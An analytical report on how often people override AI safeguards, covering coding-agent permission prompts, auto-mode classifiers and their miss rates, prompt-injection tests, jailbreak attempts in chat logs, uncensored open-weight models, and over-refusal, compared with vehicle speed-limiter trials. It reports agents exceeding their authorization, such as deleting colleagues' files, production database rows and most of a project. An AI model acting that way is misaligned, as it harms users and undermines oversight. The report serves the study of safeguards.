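The share of users with a handwritten rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are effectively as broad, such as approving everything that starts with "python". Nearly everyone who writes a rule lets almost anything through if these are shares of all command-line users, and about half do if they are shares of users with rules.

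The 62% figure has the same weakness as the surveys in which drivers admitted switching off a warning. It counts people who once chose "don't ask again" for a harmless command together with people who never see a prompt.

The share of sessions that start in bypass mode is more informative. It is 25%, well above the 6.8% of the time that French drivers had the LAVIA limiter switched off. Bypass sessions may also run longer than others and so account for more than a quarter of commands. However, some of these users were presumably working on isolated machines, as Anthropic recommends, and the figure doesn't separate them from people who let an agent run without permission prompts on their main computer.

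Trębacz and colleagues found similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had given standing approval for launching a second, unrestricted copy of Codex. The researchers think frequent prompts push users towards such rules and towards Full Access, Codex's version of bypass mode.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* supports this explanation. Of 290 user reports about agents and files, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Another 31 involved prompts that lacked the information users needed to decide. People seldom report sessions that go well, so these counts don't measure how risky automatic approval is.

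### One dangerous command among the safe ones

Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then tested the same commands on the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, a model that decides whether to block each action.

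The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from those.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

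The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Having them check whatever the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the total caught only from 89% to just under 90%. The difference between the two refusal rates is uncertain because there were so few refusals, but the testers clearly didn't catch most of what the classifier missed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the alert fatigue that researchers suspect in doctors. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command. If it didn't, some of the drop could be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked quickly.

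Developers working on their own projects probably catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that a study wouldn't let them wreck anything. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so it is unclear whether they read the prompts and misjudged them or didn't read them.

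The company was about to make the classifier its default and published the experiment to support that decision, which is a reason to want an independent replication. However, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for small design choices to explain.

Another experiment suggests that people can do much better in easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked an average of 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

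These participants also had nothing at stake, so a lack of stakes alone can't explain the testers' 13.6%. Yan's prompts numbered only 18 and described each action in plain language. More than a third called for a refusal, so participants soon had reason to be alert. Dangerous commands are much rarer in real coding work.

In a second group, a model handled the actions it considered safe and left participants only ten to decide, including all seven excessive ones. They blocked 53.9% of the seven, so fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, such as "ask" or "never" for spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of the seven overall. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which somewhat weakens the comparison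 with the others.

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also used a model to look for harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall if the safety system flagged auto mode sessions three times as often. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen different modes for different work.

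### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

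Anthropic points out that everyone started with manual approval, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people switching to the setting they prefer. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The veterans were also unusually heavy users. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Grouping users by their total number of sessions, as the UK researchers grouped drivers by distance, would show whether the same people had changed their habits.

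Interruptions are also a weak replacement for approvals as a safety measure. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. Interruptions also come after the agent has started, so they may be too late to stop an action like deleting a folder, which can take less than a second.

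This matters only if the action is hard to undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about eight that can't be undone by interrupting it.

### What developers say about their own checking

Two independent surveys from autumn 2026 suggest that people working on their own projects commonly approve agent actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one kind without looking closely. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

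Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Sixty-one percent of them often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

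Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much people used agents. Developers who approve without looking may run into more problems, so the gap doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

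Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| How practitioners handle permission prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check writing, deleting or extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |

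Nearly half of the practitioners said they read prompts carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. The gap may partly reflect different people and conditions, but people also tend to overstate how careful they are. The last row suggests that practitioners pay more attention to prompts that look risky, much as doctors override some types of alert more than others. That works only if the prompt shows the risk, and a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show it.

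### Auto mode replaces the user with a classifier

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. It then lets through most actions that only read files or edit them inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. It also suspends very broad allow-rules, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't read the web pages and files the agent has opened, which might contain an attacker's instructions. In the design Anthropic first described, a quick first stage blocked anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasoned about whatever the first had flagged.

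When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Users can override most of these blocks by approving the blocked action from a list or by telling the agent in a message that it may go ahead. The message has to be specific. For instance, a user who wants the agent to overwrite a project's shared history has to name the branch (the version of the code) that it may overwrite.

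Some blocks are "hard denials", which nobody can override while auto mode is on. They cover sending code or passwords to outside parties, and companies can add others. To go ahead, a user must turn off auto mode, which also turns off this limiter, or run the command personally.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, and later for terminal sessions on every plan. People who had already set a different default could keep it. The change may therefore have moved careful users who relied on the standard prompts into auto mode, while many bypass users stayed in bypass mode. The bypass users had the most to gain from switching.

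### Similar checks in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's version for Codex, Auto-review, is described by the company as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits of the sandbox stay the same. The reviewer refused seven requests in the sample of 10,000 actions. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so it interrupted users three times instead of 720.

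The code editor Cursor has made a similar check the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

These figures show that automatic review spares users many interruptions, but they don't measure safety, because a checker that approved everything would never interrupt anyone.

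### How often the classifiers are wrong

The two-stage classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, but it would also have let fewer dangerous actions through. The full system missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

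In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly labelled the action as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, hasn't approved overwriting the project's history.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety startup, to attack the classifier, then used the results to strengthen it. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

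Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 128 tasks with deliberately vague instructions and recorded which actions each product's checker approved.

| Test | Checker | Bad actions allowed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases of agents going too far | Claude Code | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 (ordinary work) |
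| Anthropic, invented data leaks | Claude Code | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands shown to testers | Claude Code | 11% of 1,053 | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues, invented cases of agents going too far | Codex | 9.7% | – |
| Yang and colleagues, vague instructions | Claude Code | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues, vague instructions | Codex | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Yang and colleagues, vague instructions | Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

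The last three rows are high mainly because the checkers lacked information. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't say so, and the checker approved deleting a colleague's files. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

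When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's checker missed 8% of the actions it should have blocked, Qwen Code's missed 20%, and Codex's missed between 20% and 26%. All three also blocked fewer good actions than before. Some of Codex's remaining misses were actions that its checker identified as unauthorised but approved because the likely damage was small.

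A user who reads the prompt may know the missing rule, such as whose files are whose, but the classifier can't apply it unless someone has written it down. Whether auto mode is safer than the prompts therefore depends on the user and the task. Auto mode is clearly safer than bypass mode, where nobody checks anything, and probably safer than relying on someone who clicks through prompts. The classifier catches 83% of dangerous actions, and to match it users would have to catch six times as many as Anthropic's testers did. But it caught fewer than half of the bad actions that followed from vague instructions, and an attentive user could well do better. Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

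*Shall We Approve?* (2026) suggests that automatic checkers, like people answering prompts, often can't tell from the text of a command what it will do. In one set of tests, agents caused harm in 19.7% of tasks with no checker and in 14.8% to 18.8% with one of five checkers that judged commands by their text. In a harder set, Claude Code's agent caused harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with its built-in classifier and in 6.9% when the researchers substituted their own checker, which receives a report of the command's observed effects. The researchers were promoting a new system on tests that suited it, but the size of the improvement makes a good case for showing effects to human users as well.

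Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, support auto mode less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 720 such attacks on each of several models. None worked on Claude in auto mode, but only 0.09% on average worked in bypass mode, so auto mode's classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The results are better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer, which cut the success rate against Codex from 19% to about 6%.

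The most effective safeguard in the tests by Yang and colleagues was writing the limits into the instructions. When they reran the tasks from the start with this change, none of the three agents proposed an action outside the limits in 384 runs. However, the researchers took those limits from the answer key, and users who write their own will leave some out.

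## Chat models and open-weight models whose guardrails users can remove

Besides the permission prompts that govern what an agent does, there are guardrails on what a model says. No company seems to publish how often customers turn these down or off, so researchers have had to count what they can see from outside. They have found thousands of freely shared models that no longer refuse requests because someone altered them. In a study of 2.2 million logged conversations, researchers classed about 5% as attempts to get past a model's safeguards. After a refusal, users of several models were 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation.

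### Filters that developers can adjust

A company that builds an app on another company's model usually connects to it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The provider may run a content filter and let the developer choose how strict it is.

Google's Gemini API has two layers of safety filters, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*. One blocks severe harms such as child exploitation, and developers can't change it. The other covers harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and developers choose a threshold for each. This second layer is off by default, according to Google's *Safety settings*, because the company considers the model safe enough without it for most uses. An earlier version of the settings page had a stricter default, which blocked anything with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe.

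Most developers who run without the adjustable filter may never have touched the setting, so their number is weak evidence of how many decided against it. The same problem applies to counting American cars with the audible speed warning off, since the warning may have been off when they left the factory.

A filter that uses only the probability that text is harmful can block a mild insult but let through a serious threat that it rates as less likely to be harmful. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the default method in the company's cloud service uses both probability and severity.

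Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure service and gives developers less freedom. According to a 2024 version of *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, any customer could change the filters' thresholds, but turning a filter off required approval. Only "managed customers" could apply, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones.

| Service | Default | Who can relax it |
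|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, severe harms | On | Nobody |
| Gemini API, four adjustable categories | Off | Any developer |
| Azure OpenAI (2024) | Blocks medium and high severity | Any customer can change the threshold; only approved customers can turn it off |

The people chatting with the app don't choose these settings, just as New York's city drivers don't choose the limiter's threshold, which their employer sets. One developer's choice may apply to a million users or to ten, so even knowing the share of developers who turn the filter off wouldn't show how many conversations took place without it. Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have released either figure.

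### Adult content in ChatGPT

The Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that OpenAI has discussed letting adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, but has repeatedly postponed this "adult mode" and has no launch date. As of September 2026, the existing restrictions still applied to everyone, so researchers had no opt-outs to count.

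OpenAI has added a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically moves users into it if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The restrictions cover suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, according to Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager would also get the stricter version. Unlike a false alarm in a car, which concerns one stretch of road, this error would affect every conversation until someone corrected it.

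### One alteration serves everyone who downloads it

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own computer and alter it so that it stops refusing requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that the original developer can't oversee or control what users then do with it.

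A driver who overrides a limiter does so once, in one car, and the next driver has to do the same. But once someone removes the guardrail from an open-weight model, other people can download the altered copy without needing the skill to make it. Some of them may not have been looking for a model without a guardrail. People who download the copy also never perform an override that a log could record.

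The number of people who remove a model's guardrail can be tiny compared with the number who use the altered model. Bypass mode in a coding agent differs because each user has to turn it on.

A developer can make altering a model less useful by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The safety report cites evidence that this prevents misuse more robustly, presumably because a model can't reproduce what it never learned, even without guardrails. But the report describes the available protections for open-weight models as immature overall.

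### How many altered models people share

Two studies counted models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used software to trace which models were derived from which. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, searched for keywords and used a model to classify the results.

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
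|---|---|---|
| Publication dates of the models | March 2022 to March 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| What counts | Any model without proper safeguards | Models whose safeguards someone removed |
| Models, including compressed copies | 11,598 | 11,635 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 (75%) | 8,164 (70%) |
| Average downloads per model | 15,461 | Not reported |

The similar totals are partly a coincidence, since the studies used different definitions and periods. Both found that most of the files were compressed copies, which need less memory and can run on an ordinary computer. The 10a Labs total consists of 3,471 altered originals and an average of 2.4 copies of each. This count is rough, because nobody checked the classifier's accuracy against human judgments.

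The people who alter models are mostly different from the people who spread them. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that published altered originals, and 61% of these published only one. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies.

One of those three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had posted. 10a Labs says such models survive in other people's copies, but doesn't report how many of these 936 did. Someone else could compress the same originals again, so deleting an account may have little lasting effect. Still, deleting the accounts of a few of the largest redistributors would remove many more files than deleting those of the same number of people who alter models.

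Altering models has also become easier. People published about 89 altered originals a month until late 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work. Over the next four and a half months, they published an average of about 338 a month. They made slightly more than half of these with the tool, so the number made by other methods must have grown too, to roughly 150 a month, unless some people used the tool without mentioning it.

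### Downloads are a poor measure of use

The 11,598 models in the study by Lin and colleagues averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, but this total greatly overstates the demand for altered models. Seven of the ten most downloaded are developers' own releases with no guardrails removed, such as Mistral AI's first model, which had no moderation built in. Those seven account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total. Without them, the average falls to about 9,200, which is still far above the typical figure because a few popular models raise it. About 92% of the models had no more than 10,000 downloads each.

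Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* also found that downloads were concentrated, with the top 5% of providers receiving more than 60% of them.

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, either. An automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while a single download can power an app with thousands of users. 10a Labs found 1,643 apps built on altered models on the code-sharing site GitHub. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. About 30 new apps appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Most of that growth came before the new tool, and 10a Labs links the growth to altered models becoming easier to install.

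The American radio station WYSU (2026) reports that little is known about how people use open-weight models on their own computers, because the developers can't monitor them there.

Altering a model does not always remove every refusal. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to a sample of models. Models edited specifically to stop refusing answered 68% of the requests, compared with 12.5% for the models they came from. The researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so some of these replies may have been evasive or useless.

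### Attempts to get past a hosted model's refusals

When a company runs the model on its own servers, users can't alter the weights, but they can try to talk the model into complying with requests it is meant to refuse. The largest count of such attempts is in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), which combined six public collections of conversations. It classed 110,229 of 2.2 million conversations (5%) as attempts, and a third of those as successful.

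The 5% figure measures bypass attempts only loosely. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if the model's replies were toxic too. This method could therefore count swearing at a chatbot as an attack and miss a polite request for help with a serious crime.

The data also include 78,449 conversations from two hacking events that recruited people to test models' safeguards. The rate in the remaining conversations would be 1.5% if all of those were attempts and 5.1% if none were. The researchers inspected a sample and found that most of the event conversations weren't attempts, so the rate is probably closer to 5.1%.

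These collections are not a sample of today's users, since many of the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and took place on research sites that attracted enthusiasts and testers. In the only collection with dates covering a long period, users' messages stayed about equally toxic, while the models' replies became less toxic after June 2023. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to model updates. The success rate can therefore fall while the rate of attempts stays steady.

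Nobody seems to have published what share of attempts comes from the most persistent users. The largest collection, with a million conversations, doesn't identify users. The best clue is *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of what people do after a refusal. *RAW* includes a group of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations that began with a request moderation software rated at least slightly risky. The group had 29,936 conversations from 10,130 users, or about three each. After a refusal, 78% of the follow-up messages containing text repeated the request or pushed it further.

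When Kireyev accounted for the same people appearing repeatedly, his margin of error for this group grew more than sixfold. If every user had contributed three conversations, the margin could not have doubled, so a few very heavy users must have strongly influenced the result. Similarly, ten drivers made 80% of the override presses in the Dutch limiter trial. But the heaviest chatbot users may not make most of the bypass attempts. Some of the logs contain anonymised user identifiers, so researchers could count each user's attempts.

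### What users do after a refusal

People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so comparing refused users with others would be misleading. Kireyev instead used the randomness in chat models' responses. The same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another, so he could compare what the two users did next. For one model, this method reduced the apparent effect of a refusal from 21 percentage points to 3.

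He had enough data for precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. Refusals made users less likely to send another message in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and conversations | Change in share of users who continued | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 points | Yes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | −13.4 points | Yes |
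| GPT-4, January 2024 version | −9.8 points | Yes |
| GPT-4o, general sample | −7.6 points | Yes |
| GPT-4o, sample with more risky requests | −2.9 points | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.2 points | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, sample with more risky requests | +8.2 points | No |

The two GPT-4o results are from the same version of the model, so at least some of the difference must come from the users. People who seek out risky material may be more willing to try again.

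A user who stops replying may have given up, opened a new chat to reword the request, or switched to another product. The study follows only one conversation at a time, so it can't distinguish these cases and probably undercounts rephrasing.

Rephrasing is common even without a refusal. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified messages from another sample of chatbot logs and found that 31% of all user messages, and about 43% of those after the first in a conversation, were renewed attempts at an earlier request. Most of these users explained what they wanted changed, so many were probably just correcting a poor answer. The 78% in Kireyev's group is much higher, but his users were unusual and the two studies classified messages differently.

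There is little direct evidence on how often refusals make people switch products. Kireyev cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. Models won 36% of comparisons when they answered normally, but only 8% when they refused on ethical grounds. Switching products takes more effort than voting, though. 10a Labs describes one alternative available to users, a commercial service that sells access to well-known models alongside others it advertises as uncensored. Its customers can avoid refusals without altering anything themselves.

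### Softer refusals and warnings

The wording of a refusal affects how much people resent it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people play users with harmless or malicious motives and rate a chatbot's replies. Participants disliked flat refusals most. Replies that offered general information but no usable details more than halved the negative reaction. Participants still preferred full answers, even when playing someone malicious. Because they were playing a role, their ratings don't show whether a softer refusal would stop a determined user from trying again.

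People may prefer a wrong answer to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mixture of correct answers, invented answers and refusals. Participants were less satisfied with the refusals than with the invented answers, although they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. These refusals were due to missing or conflicting information, so people might react differently when a model refuses because a request is dangerous.

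Warnings may be easier to accept because they leave the answer in place. Earlier experiments that Nahar and colleagues cite found that warnings helped people recognise invented answers. But no public figures seem to show how often ordinary users check an answer because of the reminder underneath it.

### Wrongful refusals

Providers don't seem to publish how often their models wrongly refuse real users. Nahar and colleagues report that model families differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests in tests. In one test of factual questions, a version of Llama 3.1 invented answers least often when it did respond, but it refused 57% of the questions it should have answered. That test measured caution about facts, so the 57% is not a rate of safety refusals.

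Kireyev's matched conversations provide some evidence from real use. In one pair, two people sent the same request for a violent speech by a gangster, and the same model refused one and answered the other. Whatever the right policy is, at least one of those decisions was wrong. Each of his largest groups contained hundreds of pairs in which the model treated nearly identical requests differently. We can't tell from these pairs how many of the mistakes were wrongful refusals, because in some pairs the model should have refused both times.

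Users can contest a wrongful refusal only if they notice it. A flat refusal is obvious, but people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues preferred vague replies with no explicit refusal. Someone with a legitimate question might assume such a reply is the best available answer and never ask again.

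## What override rates cost, and how far the road evidence carries over to AI

Drivers in the UK trials overrode the limiter for only about 9% of the distance they drove, but according to crash models based on those trials, this would eliminate more than half of the limiter's safety benefit. The harm from a given override rate depends on how dangerous the overridden use is, and nobody has measured that for AI guardrails. The road evidence is therefore a reasonable guide to how people react to an annoying check, but a poor guide to how much harm follows when they get past it.

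### Crashes each kind of ISA would prevent

*Speed Limit Adherence and its Effect on Road Safety and Climate Change* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2008) estimated how many accidents each kind of ISA would prevent in Britain. The first two rows of the table assume that every suitable vehicle has ISA. The last two rows cover a gradual introduction between 2010 and 2070.

| Accidents prevented | Advisory | Overridable limiter | Non-overridable limiter |
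|---|---|---|---|
| Injury accidents, all roads | 2.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |
| Injury accidents, national motorways | 4.6% | 9.0% | 18.1% |
| Fatal accidents, 2010–2070 | 9% | 25% | 44% |
| Serious accidents, 2010–2070 | 4% | 19% | 40% |

The first row matches the 3%, 12% and 29% that Day and colleagues cite as reductions in serious injuries, but here they are reductions in injury accidents of every severity.

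These predictions are based on speeds because the trials were far too small to count crashes. The researchers compared drivers' speeds before and during their months with the limiter, then applied published equations that relate speed to crash risk. For advisory ISA, which the UK trials didn't test, they scaled down the limiter's effect using the French LAVIA results. They also assumed that the benefit grows in proportion to the number of vehicles with ISA, because their traffic simulations showed no point at which cars with limiters began to slow everyone else.

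No driver in the trials had a non-overridable limiter. The researchers estimated its effect from the distance drivers covered with the limiter in control, which probably overstates the benefit. Drivers in a queue had no reason to override, so that distance included much of their slowest driving. A non-overridable limiter would also apply where drivers wanted to speed, and there they would have driven at the limit. On the other hand, the trial limiter let cars creep over the limit, and a tighter one would prevent more crashes.

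The choice of equations matters even more, and Carsten and colleagues tried three sets in the UK project's final report. The table gives the results for 30 mph roads, where drivers overrode the limiter for 8.1% of the distance. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Equations | Prevented by overridable limiter | Prevented by non-overridable limiter | Share of benefit lost to overriding |
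|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred set | 15.0% | 39.6% | 62% |
| Second set | 42.9% | 63.8% | 33% |
| Third set | 19.5% | 34.3% | 43% |

The researchers prefer the first set because it best reflects what a limiter does to the highest speeds. They think the second exaggerates the benefit, particularly of a non-overridable limiter. In all three, the loss is at least four times the share of distance overridden, because drivers override to go fast and the equations assign a much higher risk to fast driving.

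Overriding also wastes fuel. Carsten and colleagues estimated that the limiter cut carbon dioxide emissions on 70 mph roads by 3.4% with overridden driving included and by 5.8% without it. Drivers overrode the limiter for 16% of the distance on those roads and lost about 41% of the reduction, although the 41% figure has the same bias as the crash estimate.

### From an override rate to lost protection

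A simple formula connects overriding with protection:

net reduction = e(1 − h)

Here e is the share of harm the layer prevents while it is active. Of the harm that would happen without the layer, h is the share that falls in overridden use. Suppose 100 crashes would happen without a limiter, 20 of them on stretches where the driver would override it. A limiter that prevents half of crashes while active would prevent 40 of the other 80.

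Logs record the share of use in which people override the limiter (d), but not the share of harm that comes from that use (h). If overridden use is k times as risky as the rest, then h = kd / (kd + 1 − d). The table works through two illustrations, which are not estimates of real harm.

| Illustration | Overridden share of use (d) | Effect when active (e) | Risk of overridden use (k) | Share of harm (h) | Net reduction |
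|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiter on 30 mph roads | 8.1% | 50% | Same as the rest | 8.1% | 46% |
| Limiter on 30 mph roads | 8.1% | 50% | 3 times | 21% | 40% |
| AI agent with bypass mode | 25% | 89% | Same as the rest | 25% | 67% |
| AI agent with bypass mode | 25% | 89% | 3 times | 50% | 45% |

The 50% for the limiter is an assumption. The AI rows combine the share of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode with the share of clearly dangerous commands that the auto mode classifier blocked, which Anthropic measured separately. Both figures could easily be wrong for real use. The classifier blocked only 46% of the bad actions that followed from vague instructions, and using that figure lowers the net reduction to 35% or 23%. But if most bypass users work on isolated machines, as Anthropic recommends, their sessions may be less risky than the rest. If they were a third as risky,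 h would be 10% and the net reduction 80%.

The formula also helps in choosing what to improve. In the last row of the table, a perfect classifier would raise the net reduction only from 45% to 50%, while halving the use of bypass mode would raise it to 62%. Permission prompts are limited more by how rarely people refuse dangerous commands than by bypass mode. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of these commands, so if real users did the same, prompts would stop less than 14% of them even if nobody used bypass mode.

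For roads, we can solve the formula for h. If a limiter prevents 28.9% of injury accidents when nobody can override it and 12.0% when drivers can, h must be about 58%. Overridden driving would then be about 14 times as risky per kilometre as other driving. Some of that difference in risk probably comes from the generous estimate for the non-overridable limiter.

The UK trials offer one direct check. Lai and colleagues counted sudden, severe braking, which they treat as a sign of a possible near miss. In the four months with the limiter on, it happened 19 times while the limiter was in control and three times in about 31,600 km of overridden driving. The overridden rate was 9.5 per 100,000 km, compared with 6.2 with the limiter in control and 9.9 in the months when it was switched off. By this measure, drivers who overrode the limiter lost its protection but were no more dangerous than they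 had been without it, which would put h at about 9%.

Three events are too few to support a conclusion, and a count doesn't reflect how much worse crashes are at higher speeds. If h is between 9% and 58%, a limiter that would prevent 29% of injury accidents without an override would prevent between 12% and 26% with one. Regulators deciding whether to allow an override would want a much narrower range.

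The formula leaves out harm that the layer itself causes, such as the treatment delays that ended the hospital trial of a nearly hard stop. It also assumes that people who override the layer behave as they would have without it.

### Five predictions from the road

The driving trials suggest five things to expect from AI guardrails, though the road evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Prediction from the road | AI record |
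|---|---|
| A stronger layer holds better | Mixed |
| Defaults matter | Untested |
| False alarms lead people to switch the layer off | Supported, mostly by users' own accounts |
| The people most at risk override most | Untested |
| Overriding grows with experience unless someone supervises | Growth supported, supervision untested |

Drivers slowed down more with limiters or pedals that resist pressure than with warnings. Auto mode likewise blocked many more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers refused, but that result compares a classifier's judgement with a person's, so it doesn't test whether a stronger block works better than a weaker one.

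Sandboxes are a better example of a strong block, and some users respond by removing them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 41 of the 290 reports involved a sandbox that was too strict for the work or too loose to protect the files inside it. When a command fails in the sandbox, some products offer to run it again outside, and repeated offers lead users to turn the sandbox off. Other protections have the same problem. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A sandbox can stop the work completely, but a limiter hardly ever prevents anyone from finishing a journey, which may be why French drivers had theirs off for only 6.8% of the time.

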